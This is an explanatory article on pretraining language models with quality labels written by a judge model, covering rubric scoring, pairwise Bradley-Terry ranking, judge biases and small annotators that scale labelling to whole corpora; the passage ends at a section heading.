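# Pretraining language models on documents labelled for quality by a judge model

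## What quality-conditioned pretraining is and where it came from

Quality-conditioned pretraining trains a language model on documents that each begin with a statement of the document's quality. Another language model, the judge, writes these statements beforehand by scoring every document against a rubric, a written list of criteria. After training, a user can put one of these statements, such as the label [high], before a prompt, and the model tends to continue in the manner of the documents that carried it. The fullest version so far is Introspective Training (IXT), which Cui, Lu and colleagues developed at NVIDIA and describe in *Introspective X Training* (2026).

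### How a language model is trained

A language model processes text as tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and repeats.

Pretraining is the long first stage. The model learns general patterns from unlabelled text, often trillions of tokens of it according to NVIDIA's *What Is AI Training?*, and nobody has to supply the right answers, because the next token of the document is the right answer. For a document made of tokens $z_1, \dots, z_T$, the next-token loss is

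$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(z_t \mid z_1, \dots, z_{t-1})$$

Each term in the loss is small when the model gives the actual next token a high probability. Suppose a document reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra". If the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01, it adds about 4.6. The training program then lowers the loss by adjusting the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions.

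The formula does not depend on whether a document is worth imitating, so a token of spam counts as much as a token from a textbook. When applied to unlabelled documents, this procedure is plain next-token training, the baseline against which researchers measure the alternatives.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters saved during training. Developers can resume training from a checkpoint, and continued pretraining means doing so with the same next-token loss, often on text from a single domain such as mathematics. Cui and colleagues, for example, started some of their runs from checkpoints already trained on 12 trillion and 18 trillion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes later and uses far less data, in the form of example conversations or worked solutions that show the model how to respond to a request.

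### Why web text is so uneven

Most pretraining text comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, an open repository of crawled pages. Developers usually take these snapshots and remove boilerplate, near-duplicates and pages that fail various quality checks, according to *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025). The remaining text still varies widely. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) lists falsehoods, offensive comments, personal information and buggy code among the things a model learns to imitate from internet text. The scoring prompt in *CuraWeb* (2026), a project on selecting web data, illustrates the range in writing alone, from garbled or unreadable text full of abnormal symbols and repetition at its lowest level to polished prose without errors at its highest.

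Some of this variety reflects purpose more than merit. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) cites pages about Apple's Tim Cook, which range from jokes about his surname to sober biographies. A good joke is still a poor example for writing an encyclopedia entry, and plain next-token training gives no signal to distinguish the two.

Poor text also uses some of a model's capacity to store knowledge. In controlled experiments, *Physics of Language Models* (2024) mixed seven junk tokens with every token of useful facts. The model's capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20, even when each useful fact appeared 100 times in training.

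### Three ways to use a quality score

Suppose every document $x$ has a quality score $R(x)$. Korbak and colleagues describe the main training objectives that use such a score. They apply some of these objectives to single sentences or lines of code, but they are easier to understand for whole documents.

Filtering discards any document whose score $R(x)$ does not exceed a threshold $t$. The objective is $\log p(x)$ if $R(x) > t$ and zero otherwise. FineWeb-Edu, a widely used web corpus, is filtered this way. A small model trained on a large model's judgements rates each page from 0 to 5 for educational value, and only pages with a rounded score of 3 or more are kept. Filtering is simple and saves the compute that would go to training on bad text. But it also discards anything useful in those pages, and Korbak and colleagues object that good text is already scarce and that a narrower corpus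 can make a model less robust.

Weighting keeps every document but gives the better ones more influence on the parameters. Korbak and colleagues use reward-weighted regression, whose objective is $\exp(R(x)/\beta)\,\log p(x)$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly the score matters. With $\beta = 0.5$, a document that scores 1 counts about 7.4 times as much as one that scores 0. However, the weight is not part of the model's input, so the model learns a single blend of good and bad writing, tilted towards the good, and a user cannot ask for one without the other.

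Conditioning keeps the document in the training data and puts a prefix $c$, which describes its quality, before the text $x$. The model learns to predict the text given that prefix, $p(x \mid c)$. It can still learn vocabulary, facts and syntax from bad pages, while associating their faults with a particular label.

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give a formula that makes the difference plain. Take the simplest case, in which every document is either good or bad, and write $h$ for the text so far and $z$ for the next token. A model trained without labels predicts a mixture:

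$$P(z \mid h) = P(\text{good} \mid h)\,P(z \mid \text{good}, h) + P(\text{bad} \mid h)\,P(z \mid \text{bad}, h)$$

The weights $P(\text{good} \mid h)$ and $P(\text{bad} \mid h)$ are the model's estimate of the document's quality, which can come only from the text so far. A clumsy prompt shifts the estimate, and with it the continuation, towards clumsy documents. An explicit quality label replaces that estimate.

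Conditioning has its own drawbacks. Someone must annotate the documents, the model still uses capacity on poor text, and the user has to choose a label. It also raises the question of how the model behaves when a prompt has no label.

### One document from judge to prompt

Cui and colleagues print several annotated documents from Crane Math, a mathematics corpus. One is a short algebra explanation that factors $2a + 6$ into $2(a + 3)$, simplifies a fraction with numerator $c(2a + 6)$, and warns against a common mistake. The fraction's denominator is missing, so the text includes an answer for each of two possibilities and a request for the reader to clarify.

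The judge model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads this document with the rubric and scores it from 1 to 5 on five criteria: writing style (4), expertise (3), educational value (5), factual density and accuracy (5), and efficiency (4). It then gives an overall score of 4 and a critique: "Strong educational value and accuracy offset minor polish and precision issues." The scores and critique make up the document's annotation.

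A fixed table turns the overall score into a quality label. The five labels are [low], [medium-low], [medium], [medium-high] and [high], so the algebra text becomes [medium-high]. The label is ordinary text that the model reads as ordinary tokens, and the vocabulary needs no new symbols. (In another version of the method the critique takes the label's place.)

For training, a program puts the label before the document and applies the next-token loss to the whole sequence, including the label. Nothing else about pretraining changes. When the model predicts the line that factors $2a + 6$, its context includes the label [medium-high]. Over many documents, the model learns to associate each label with whatever texts of that grade have in common.

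To use the model, someone puts a label in front of a new algebra problem. With [medium-high], the model should write something like the explanation above, helpful but a little imprecise. The obvious choice is [high], the label for an overall score of 5. The judge gave that score to a worked answer in the same corpus on how to test statistically whether dogs are heavier than cats.

A label records one judge's opinion under one rubric. In the algebra example, the judge gave full marks for facts to a text that never makes clear which fraction is being simplified. Anything the judge overlooks or overrates affects the label, and therefore what the model learns to associate with it.

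### From control codes to critiques

Castillo and colleagues trace the practice of generating text from explicit attributes to work by Ficler and Goldberg in 2017. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, applied it at the scale of a general language model, with 1.63 billion parameters and 140 gigabytes of text. Each training sequence began with a control code for its source, such as Wikipedia, a books collection or a particular Reddit forum. These codes took little work to assign, because the source of a text is usually recorded when someone collects it. Pages from the open web began with their full address. A user could also ask for a product review with a given star rating, but that rating reflects the reviewer's opinion of the product rather than how well the review is written. CTRL contributed an interface in which the same tags are used in training and in generation.

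The idea of asking for a good outcome came from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to act from numerical rewards. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) treated records of past behaviour as sequences to predict, much like text. It placed the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards still to come, before each action. In the paper's introductory example, an agent moves through a network of points towards a goal and gets a reward of −1 for every step it is not at the goal, so a walk with five such steps ahead has a return-to-go of −5. The training data contain only random walks. When the experimenter then asks for the highest possible return, the model produces the actions that went with high returns, which are the short paths. The tag was now a number on a scale, and a user could request the top of that scale from a model trained on mediocre examples.

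*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) combined the two ideas for language. It started with a pretrained model that wrote continuations, which an automatic scorer rated, for toxicity in one experiment. *Quark* sorted these samples by score into equal groups, five in the toxicity experiment, and gave each group its own reward token. The model then trained on the samples with their tokens in front, under a penalty that kept its predictions close to those of the original model. For the next round, it wrote new samples with the best token in front. Ximing Lu, Prithviraj Ammanabrolu and Yejin Choi worked on *Quark* and later on Introspective Training (IXT), and the two methods are very similar. One difference is that a reward token in *Quark* reflects how a sample ranks against the rest of the pool, whereas a label from the IXT rubric is meant to hold for a document on its own.

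*Quark* corrected a model after pretraining. Korbak and colleagues moved the tokens into pretraining. They compared several objectives, one of which put a good or bad token before each sentence or line of code. The text was now human writing from the web and code repositories, and training included the tokens from the first step. The purpose was still to avoid unwanted output, such as insults, private data or badly formatted Python. Around the same time, SteerLM used a similar method in supervised fine-tuning, labelling each reply with scores for several attributes. *HelpSteer* (2023) applied SteerLM to Llama 2 models.

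Gao and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to make pretraining more efficient in general. They put web addresses in front of documents and removed them for a final stretch of training. A web address is only an indirect sign of quality. A few months later, *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) tested a direct one, using FineWeb-Edu's educational scores as prefixes, and *Beyond URLs*, by Fan and colleagues, repeated the test with a finer scale. The scores derive from a large language model's judgements, so these prefixes were already very similar to IXT's quality labels.

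Conditioning on written feedback developed separately. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that reducing a comment to a single number discards most of its content. They trained models on responses paired with the comments themselves, so that the models could be conditioned on a favourable comment when used.

Almost every part of Introspective Training therefore has a precedent, and Cui and colleagues claim only that the combination is new. They have a judge assess documents on five criteria instead of educational value alone, provide the assessment as either a label or a critique, and use the same method in pretraining, continued pretraining and SFT. They aim to make the model more capable, especially in mathematics and code, whereas the efforts of 2022 and 2023 aimed to suppress bad output.

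In November 2026, Castillo and colleagues took this work in another direction. Their larger model receives a new selection from 844 semantic features for each segment of text, instead of one label for the whole document. These features enter through a separate part of the network that the prompt cannot alter.

### The benchmarks

Comparisons between these models rest largely on public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. Five of them matter most for the results of Introspective Training:

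- GSM8K: word problems in grade-school mathematics that take several steps of arithmetic.
- MATH: harder problems from school mathematics competitions.
- HumanEval: short Python functions to write from a description, with automatic tests to check them.
- MBPP: basic Python exercises, which automatic tests also check.
- MMLU: multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects.

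## How a judge model scores a document

Introspective Training (IXT) uses Qwen3-30B-A3B as its judge. This open model from Alibaba has about 30 billion parameters, of which roughly 3 billion are active for each token. Cui and colleagues ran it over their data once, before training, and kept the results fixed, so no later step corrects its mistakes.

### The rubric

The prompt tells the judge to act as an expert who gives feedback on pretraining documents, and to rate a text from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

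- Writing style: fluent, grammatical and polished language that keeps a reader interested.
- Expertise: advanced concepts and ideas that assume the reader already knows the field.
- Educational value: clear explanations, often step by step or with examples, and questions, comparisons or summaries that help a learner.
- Fact density and accuracy: many specific and non-trivial facts, all of them correct.
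- Efficiency: no repetition, and no sentence that adds nothing.

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had already used versions of the first four criteria to select pretraining data in *QuRating*. They looked for criteria that apply to many kinds of text, depend more on content than on surface features, and complement one another. Cui and colleagues added efficiency and made accuracy part of the criterion on facts. In *QuRating*, that criterion covered only which text contains more facts and trivia, with a preference for obscure ones.

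A higher score on this rubric does not always mean a better text. The expertise score rises with difficulty, so a faultless lesson for beginners scores low. A single score covers both fact density and accuracy, so a text with a few correct but familiar facts can get the same 3 as a dense text with some errors. The prompt also describes only what a good text looks like, so the judge has to decide what separates a 2 from a 3. FineWeb-Edu's prompt defines its scores more explicitly, because the judge adds points as a page meets further requirements.

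### From reasoning to an overall score

The judge first reasons about the document in free text. A language model chooses each token based on everything before it, so the scores can draw on that reasoning. The judge then writes its assessment in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. The JSON has one entry for each criterion and a last one for the overall score. Each entry gives a score followed by a short explanation, so the explanation justifies a score the judge has already written. The explanation of the overall score serves as the document's critique.

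If the output does not fit this format, the judge tries again up to three times, and Cui and colleagues discard the sample if it still fails. They report valid output in the vast majority of cases. A very small judge would produce invalid output more often. In *Judging Quality Across Languages* (JQL), Ali, Brack and colleagues (2025) had twelve models rate web pages from 0 to 5. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, gave a substantial share of invalid scores, while the three they chose gave few or none.

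The judge assigns the overall score itself, rather than a program averaging the five criteria. Cui and colleagues describe the judge as learning a "latent aggregation function", an unwritten way of combining the scores. This lets the judge treat a serious factual error as decisive in one document and as a minor flaw in another, but nobody can state the weights or check that they stay the same across a corpus. The three annotated documents in the paper do not reveal any special weighting. The algebra text described earlier has an average of 4.2 and an overall score of 4, and the text on dogs and cats has fives throughout.

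Only the overall score determines the quality label. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, object to single scores because they merge several dimensions of quality and prevent users from selecting on just one. Their small models annotate 18 properties of a document, including intended audience and reasoning depth. In IXT, a critique can preserve some of the detail that a label such as [medium] leaves out.

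### The geometry example

The third annotated document shows how much a label can leave out. It is a solution to a textbook exercise in logic, built on the sentence "If I live in Los Angeles, then I live in California." The text gives the contrapositive, which swaps the two halves of the sentence and negates both, the converse, which only swaps them, and the inverse, which only negates them. It correctly marks the first as true and the other two as false, explains each answer, and collects the results in a table. The judge's assessment, in abridged form, was:

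| Criterion | Score | Judge's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing style | 3 | Correct and clear, but dry and formulaic |
| Expertise | 2 | Basic logic with everyday examples and no prerequisites |
| Educational value | 4 | Structured examples and a clear table that suit beginners |
| Fact density and accuracy | 3 | Accurate, but the facts are common knowledge |
| Efficiency | 5 | No filler, and every element has a purpose |
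| Overall | 3 | Teaches the basics well, but lacks depth and unusual facts |

The average is 3.4, so the overall score again equals the rounded average, and the document gets the label [medium]. Nothing in it is wrong, but it loses points because it is elementary, most people know where Los Angeles is, and its prose is plain. A document that scored 3 on all five criteria would probably get the same label.

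The top score for efficiency is hard to defend, because the document opens with the textbook's title, authors and ISBN, and its table repeats all four statements from the text above it. A more careful judge might have given efficiency a 3. The average would then have been 3.0, and the label would probably have been the same. Because the judge reduces five scores to one, an error on one criterion often doesn't change the label. Errors that affect several criteria are more serious.

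### Comparing documents in pairs

Scores from 1 to 5 work best when documents vary widely in quality. When a curated set of SFT examples contains hardly any bad ones, the judge gives most of them similar scores. If nine in ten examples get a 4, the labels provide almost no information about which are better. For such sets, Cui and colleagues developed a second procedure, in which the same judge reads two examples and decides which would be more useful for training.

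The pairwise prompt has its own criteria, written for worked solutions. The judge has to verify the final answer, check that each step of the reasoning follows, compare the solution's length with what an expert would need, and give credit for harder problems. It analyses both examples at length before it returns A, B or a tie, with a short reason. Each example takes part in seven comparisons, and each comparison involves two examples, so a set of 100,000 examples requires 350,000 comparisons.

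There is some evidence that judges do better when they compare documents in pairs. Wettig and colleagues ranked ten documents by writing style and asked GPT-3.5 to reproduce the ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.61 when the model rated each document separately from 1 to 10, and 0.79 when it compared all 45 pairs. Ignoring ties, the model ordered about 80% of the pairs correctly with separate ratings and about 90% with comparisons. Ten documents is a very small sample, however, and the advantage may be smaller for a current judge that reasons before it answers, since GPT-3.5 is several generations old.

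Language models that compare two texts also tend to favour one position, such as the first. Cui and colleagues therefore randomise the order. Wettig and colleagues ran their judge on every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which takes twice as much compute but removes more of the bias. With only seven comparisons in random order, some documents will appear in the favoured position more often than others.

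The next step turns wins and losses into one number per document. Cui and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that also suits sports results. It assigns each document $i$ a strength $\gamma_i$, and the probability that the judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\gamma_i}}{e^{\gamma_i} + e^{\gamma_j}}$$

Suppose document A has a strength of 1.2, B has 0.3, C has −0.4 and D has −1.1. For A against B, the formula gives $3.32 / (3.32 + 1.35)$, so the judge should prefer A about 71% of the time. A should beat D about 91% of the time, and B should beat C about 67% of the time. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the two strengths, so adding 5 to every document's strength would not change them.

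In practice the strengths are unknown, so a program infers them from the judge's choices. It searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable, counting a tie as half a win for each side. If A had won three of four comparisons with B and there were no other results, the best gap would be the one that gives A a 75% chance of winning, which is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. With thousands of documents, the program fits all the strengths together, so four wins against strong opponents lead to a higher strength than four wins against weak ones. Since only gaps matter, the program fixes one document's strength at zero during the search, then shifts all the strengths so that they average zero.

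Cut-offs at the 10th, 30th, 60th and 85th percentiles then divide the strengths into five labels. In a set of 20 documents, the weakest two get [low], the next four [medium-low], the next six [medium], the next five [medium-high] and the strongest three [high]. Cui and colleagues did not tune these cut-offs against benchmark results.

This procedure guarantees that the labels spread out, but it also makes them relative, like the reward tokens in *Quark*. The top 15% of the set is labelled [high], however good or bad the set is. The SFT runs started from a model that had already learned the five labels from rubric scores, so the labels meant different things in pretraining and SFT. This does not seem to have done much harm, as pairwise labels gave a slightly higher benchmark average than rubric labels on the one SFT set where Cui and colleagues tried both.

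### Where scores lose their meaning

Cui and colleagues acknowledge that some criteria, such as expertise and fact density, may overlap. An advanced text usually contains many specialised facts, so it can get credit twice for the same property. Wettig and colleagues found no strong correlation between their four criteria, but their judge answered a separate question for each. The IXT judge writes all five scores in a single response, so the earlier scores are in its context when it produces the later ones. A high early score could therefore raise the scores that follow. The geometry example, with scores from 2 to 5, at least shows that the judge can distinguish between the criteria.

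A more serious problem is that a 4 in one field may not mean the same as a 4 in another. The IXT prompt gives no domain-specific guidance, and Cui and colleagues list uneven calibration among its weaknesses. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, examined this problem for FineWeb-Edu's educational score. They sorted web pages into 26 domains and scored 20,000 from each with FineWeb-Edu's small annotator, which imitates a large judge. Science scored near the top, as expected. The differences between domains were large enough that filtering at the usual threshold of 3 would overrepresent some subjects and underrepresent others.

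Part of that difference may be fair, since science pages probably teach more than most. But the difference affects conditioning as well as filtering. If science and fiction are equally common in a corpus, and the judge gives [high] to 30% of the science pages and 5% of the fiction, then six out of seven [high] pages are science, and the label reflects subject matter as well as quality. A model trained on these labels could associate [high] with scientific topics and vocabulary, so prompting it with [high] would be of little use to someone who wants a good short story.

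Even good code can score poorly when the rubric does not fit code. Cui and colleagues applied their five criteria to SwallowCode, and only about 3.5% of the corpus received an overall score of 5, even though a language model had already rewritten the code samples to make them clearer and more correct, as described in *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code* (2025). The criteria do not cover whether the code runs, whether it has a sensible modular structure, or whether its algorithm is fast.

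Cui and colleagues had a coding agent search the judge's critiques and write representative ones for each score. Two of these fault code for not being an essay or a lesson. One, for a score of 2, begins "Strong technical implementation but fundamentally misaligned with educational purpose". The other, for a score of 1, dismisses the text as a code snippet to which only efficiency applies. Cui and colleagues also suspect that the judge confused convention with quality and gave higher scores to tidy boilerplate. This may be why the top label has odd effects on code when the model is used.

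One defence of the broad rubric is that a label can be useful without matching a programmer's idea of quality, as long as it separates documents that differ in some consistent way. The model can learn whatever pattern the labels follow, and a user can test which label works best. This is plausible, but a label that reads [high] then loses much of its appeal, because the user can no longer tell from the word what to expect.

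Little evidence so far suggests that a language model's scores are a strong guide to code quality. The SwallowCode project tried removing every sample that a language model scored below 6. This improved results on HumanEval by less than one point over filtering with a linter, a program that uses fixed rules to check code for errors and poor style.

### Agreement with human readers

Cui and colleagues do not report comparing their judge's scores with human ratings. The most detailed evidence on judges of this kind comes from JQL, which tested only educational value. Ali and colleagues took 511 English web pages from FineWeb-Edu's annotated data, with 100 at each score from 0 to 4 and the 11 available at score 5. Fifteen people from their laboratory, mostly computer scientists, rated the pages using FineWeb-Edu's prompt as instructions. Three of them rated each page.

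The human ratings are also uncertain. In a pilot without a training session, some raters misunderstood the task even though they had written guidelines. After training, a majority of raters agreed on a score for 78.5% of the pages. For 86% of them, the highest and lowest ratings were at most two points apart, which is still a considerable gap on a scale from 0 to 5. Ali and colleagues looked at the pages with the widest disagreement and concluded that their educational value really was a matter of opinion.

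They then translated the pages into 35 European languages and asked the twelve models to rate them. They compared the results with the human scores by Spearman correlation, which, like Kendall's tau, measures whether two rankings agree. The averages over all 35 languages for seven of the judges were:

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.68 |
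| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0.68 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.63 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.46 |

These figures indicate that a judge usually ranks a good page above a bad one but often misorders pages of similar quality. Larger models judge better up to a point, but Ali and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as well as the 72-billion-parameter one. They did not test Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is newer and reasons before it scores, so it may do better than the older models. However, the sample was unusually varied, and a judge may rank ordinary web pages less accurately because most of them score similarly low for educational value.

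A judge can rank pages well but still score them higher or lower than people do. Gemma-3-27B had the best correlation in the study but was among the worst at matching human scores exactly, because its ratings tended to be about one point too high. At a threshold of 3, it would keep many more pages than Mistral. Ali and colleagues therefore recommend percentile cut-offs, chosen separately for each judge. IXT uses a fixed table to convert scores to labels for its pretraining data, so changing the judge could move many documents from [medium] to [medium-high] even though their text is the same. This would do no harm within a single training run, since the model learns whatever labels it is given, but it would cause problems if a developer labelled half of a corpus with one judge and half with another.

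The three best judges also agreed with each other more than with people. Their scores had a correlation of 0.83 with each other and roughly 0.7 with the human ratings. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the two figures come from different sets of pages and averaging three human opinions does not remove all the noise. But if the judges share certain preferences, using a second model to check the first will not reveal them.

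*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a project that classifies web documents, reports a more favourable comparison. Six people labelled 1,150 documents by subject, document type, reasoning depth and education level, with three people working on each half. Each of the six agreed more with two strong language models than with the other people, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Either the models were close to a consensus and individuals differed from it in different ways, or the task left a lot to personal interpretation. In both cases, a single human reader would not obviously be a better judge.

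### Preference for a polished style

Agreement on average can hide consistent errors on certain kinds of text. To look for one such error, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had Qwen 2.5 72B rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to preserve the information. They then scored both versions with three small annotators that other groups had trained on the scores of larger judges.

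All three annotators gave higher scores to pages rewritten in the style of Wikipedia. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49 with FineWeb-Edu's annotator, and from about 1.2 to 1.6 with the two from NVIDIA. Depending on the annotator, 5% to 7% of the pages moved from rejection to acceptance at a threshold of 3. Scores rose in all 26 domains. Some of the rise may be justified, because a well-organised page is easier to learn from and automatic rewriting sometimes changes the content.

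To find out whether the errors came from the small annotators or from the judge used to train them, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz asked people to rate 100 documents under the same prompt. The judge, Llama 3.1 70B, scored these documents 0.77 points higher than the human raters did. However, the documents were not typical, since they were chosen from those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, and the raters were master's students. In JQL's broader sample, scores from the similar Llama-3.3-70B matched the human scale well. Together, these results suggest that the judge's scores are reasonable overall but too high for documents whose style makes them seem better than they are.

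Style is one of the five criteria in the IXT rubric, so better prose should raise that score. But polish could also wrongly raise the scores for expertise or accuracy. The document on dogs and cats has bold headings, numbered steps and a section of caveats, and the judge gave it full marks on every criterion. It may deserve them, but if Qwen3-30B-A3B is biased towards this kind of presentation, as judge models usually are, the document's appearance would have helped whether or not it did.

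Research on judges that assess chatbot answers suggests that such preferences are common. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found style bias in language-model judges that ranged from 0.10 to 0.76 before any correction, and warned that it could favour heavily formatted text. Bias towards longer answers varied between model families, so a correction that works for one judge may fail for another. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for twelve biases, including length and position bias, and found most judges severely affected by many of them. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model in early 2025, was highly susceptible to several.

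Newer judges may resist these effects better, and the effects may not carry over from chatbot answers to pretraining documents. Someone could easily test this for IXT by stripping the headings and bold type from a few thousand Crane Math documents, running the judge again, and counting how many labels change.

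## How annotation is extended to a whole corpus

Cui and colleagues ran their judge on every document they labelled. The largest mixture they annotated, a general blend called Dolmino, has about 106 billion training tokens. FineWeb, an open corpus of cleaned web pages, has about 15 trillion, and a judge that reasons in writing would need an enormous amount of compute to label every page. Projects that label corpora of this size therefore use a large judge only on a sample, then train a small annotator to imitate its scores and label everything else.

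### The three stages

| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Judging | A sample of documents, each with the rubric | A score or set of labels for each sampled document |
| Training | The sampled documents, with the judge's scores as targets | A small annotator |
| Labelling | Every document in the corpus | A predicted score or set of labels for each document |

For a single numerical score, the training target is simple. If the judge gave document $x_i$ the score $s_i$, and the small annotator $f$ predicts $f(x_i)$, training usually minimises the squared error

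$$\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - s_i\right)^2$$

The small annotator learns what the rubric rewards only from the judge's scores, because its input does not include the full rubric. Where the rubric is ambiguous, it therefore learns the judge's interpretation. Researchers usually hold back some judged documents and test how well the small annotator predicts their scores.

### Regressors on text embeddings

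FineWeb-Edu made this approach common for web text. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) took 460,000 random pages from a single 2024 crawl and had Llama-3-70B score them for educational value. They passed the pages through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. They then trained a linear regression to predict the score as a weighted sum of those numbers, keeping the embedding model fixed. They trained it on 410,000 of the pages and used the other 50,000 to choose the best version. Finally, they used the regressor, trained on pages from only one of FineWeb's 96 crawls, to score all of them.

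The prompt also affects what these scores mean. Penedo and colleagues told the judge to focus on knowledge at grade-school and middle-school level so that it would not favour highly technical pages such as paper abstracts. A good research paper would probably get a mediocre score from this regressor. Other projects use the same design with a different rubric. According to *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open language model, the annotator behind the FineMath corpus was trained on a million web pages scored for clear reasoning and step-by-step solutions.

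JQL extends the design to 35 languages. Ali and colleagues had their three best judges score about 14 million documents, three times each. They chose an embedding model that gives similar numbers to texts with the same meaning in different languages, so a regressor trained on German pages also works fairly well on Dutch ones. Each judge has its own regressor, a small neural network called a head, with less than 1% of the total parameters. Each head was trained on 500,000 documents spread evenly over the languages, because more data no longer helped beyond that point.

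Computing the embedding takes most of the time, so a second head adds little to the total. Ali and colleagues suggest heads for adult content, mathematical accuracy and code quality. A code-quality head could give Introspective Training (IXT) a separate rubric for code.

### A rater trained on comparisons

Wettig and colleagues trained their small annotator on pairwise judgements. They drew 250,000 pairs of texts from SlimPajama, a large cleaned corpus. Most pairs were random, but in 50,000 of them both texts came from the same specialist source, one of five that included Wikipedia and GitHub, so that the judge also compared similar texts. GPT-3.5 judged each pair several times on each of the four criteria, and Wettig and colleagues averaged its answers into a probability $p$ that text B is better than text A.

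They then fine-tuned a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, the QuRater, to give each text a rating $s$. For one pair and one criterion, the loss is

$$-p\,\log\sigma(s_B - s_A) - (1-p)\,\log\sigma(s_A - s_B)$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns a gap between two ratings into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model. The loss is lowest when that gap gives exactly the probability $p$.

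The pairwise procedure in IXT finds a separate strength for each document in the set, so it cannot rate a document that the judge never compared. The QuRater instead calculates ratings from a document's text. It is trained on pairs, but then rates one document at a time, on all four criteria in one pass. Wettig and colleagues used it on a corpus of 260 billion tokens. Converting its ratings into labels such as [high] would require choosing cut-offs, as with the strengths in IXT.

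### Small models that write annotations

Idahl and colleagues replaced the regressor with small language models that write out a full annotation. Their propella-1 models have 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Several frontier models created the training data by annotating documents in 57 languages. The documents included code, mathematics and SFT examples. The frontier models followed a rubric of about 8,000 words, which defines the permitted values of 18 properties and covers borderline cases. The content filters of some commercial models blocked harmful documents, so people annotated a few by hand.

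The small propella-1 models learned to produce the same JSON from the document and a prompt of about 800 tokens instead of 14,000. General-purpose models did worse with only the short prompt, which suggests that fine-tuning had taught propella-1 the details that the short prompt leaves out. Most of the properties, such as commercial bias, take values from a fixed list. The models also write one sentence about each document, which the rubric says should be a neutral description of the topic, not a critique.

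*Essential-Web v1.0* follows a similar plan with an even smaller model. The company Essential AI fine-tuned a model with 0.5 billion parameters on labels from Qwen2.5-32B, then used it to label 23.6 billion documents in 12 categories.

### How well small annotators match their judges

Each project measured agreement differently, so the results below do not rank the designs.

| Small annotator | Reference | Measure | Result |
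|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu regressor | Llama-3-70B, 50,000 pages | F1 for a score of 3 or more | 0.82 |
| QuRater | GPT-3.5, held-out pairs | Preferences predicted correctly | Over 93% |
| JQL heads | Human scores | Spearman correlation | Slightly above the judges' own |
| Essential-Web's model | Other annotators' labels | Variant of Cohen's kappa | Within 3% of its judge's |
| propella-1, 4B | Gemini-3-Pro, 3,000 documents | Combined agreement | 0.779 |
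| propella-1, 0.6B | Gemini-3-Pro, 3,000 documents | Combined agreement | 0.729 |

F1 combines precision, the share of pages accepted by the small annotator that the judge also accepted, and recall, the share of the judge's accepted pages that the small annotator finds. If both are 82%, the judge would have rejected almost one in five of the pages that pass the filter. The true share may be slightly higher, because Penedo and colleagues also used the 50,000 evaluation pages to choose the best version of the regressor.

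The figure for propella-1 averages the results for 17 properties. For the eleven with ordered levels, Idahl and colleagues used a version of kappa that penalises a two-level error four times as much as a one-level error. For the five that allow several labels, they divided the number of labels both models chose by the number either chose. For example, if the reference has "instructional" and "reference" and the small model has only "instructional", the result is 0.5. They used F1 for the remaining property, whether a document contains personal information. The 4-billion-parameter model scored higher than Gemini-3-Flash, even though Gemini had the full rubric.

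JQL's heads did better than the judges they learned from, partly because the judges give mostly whole numbers, which leave many pages tied, while a head gives decimals and can rank pages within a tie. Ali and colleagues also credit the embedding model. Training on hundreds of thousands of examples probably helps too, since random errors in the judges' scores partly cancel out. The heads were noticeably weaker in Irish, Maltese and Basque, probably because the embedding model had been trained on little text in these languages.

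High agreement with a judge does not guarantee high agreement with people. *How2Everything* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 73,000 GPT-5 judgements of how-to instructions. It agreed with GPT-5 in 90.5% of cases, but with the majority of human raters in only 80.5%. Idahl and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their test, where frontier models supplied both the training labels and the reference labels and may share errors. Wettig and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-3.5, with their own preferences on pairs with obvious differences in quality. It agreed with them over 97% of the time for three criteria and 92% for facts and trivia, but ordinary pairs are harder.

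### Long documents and invalid output

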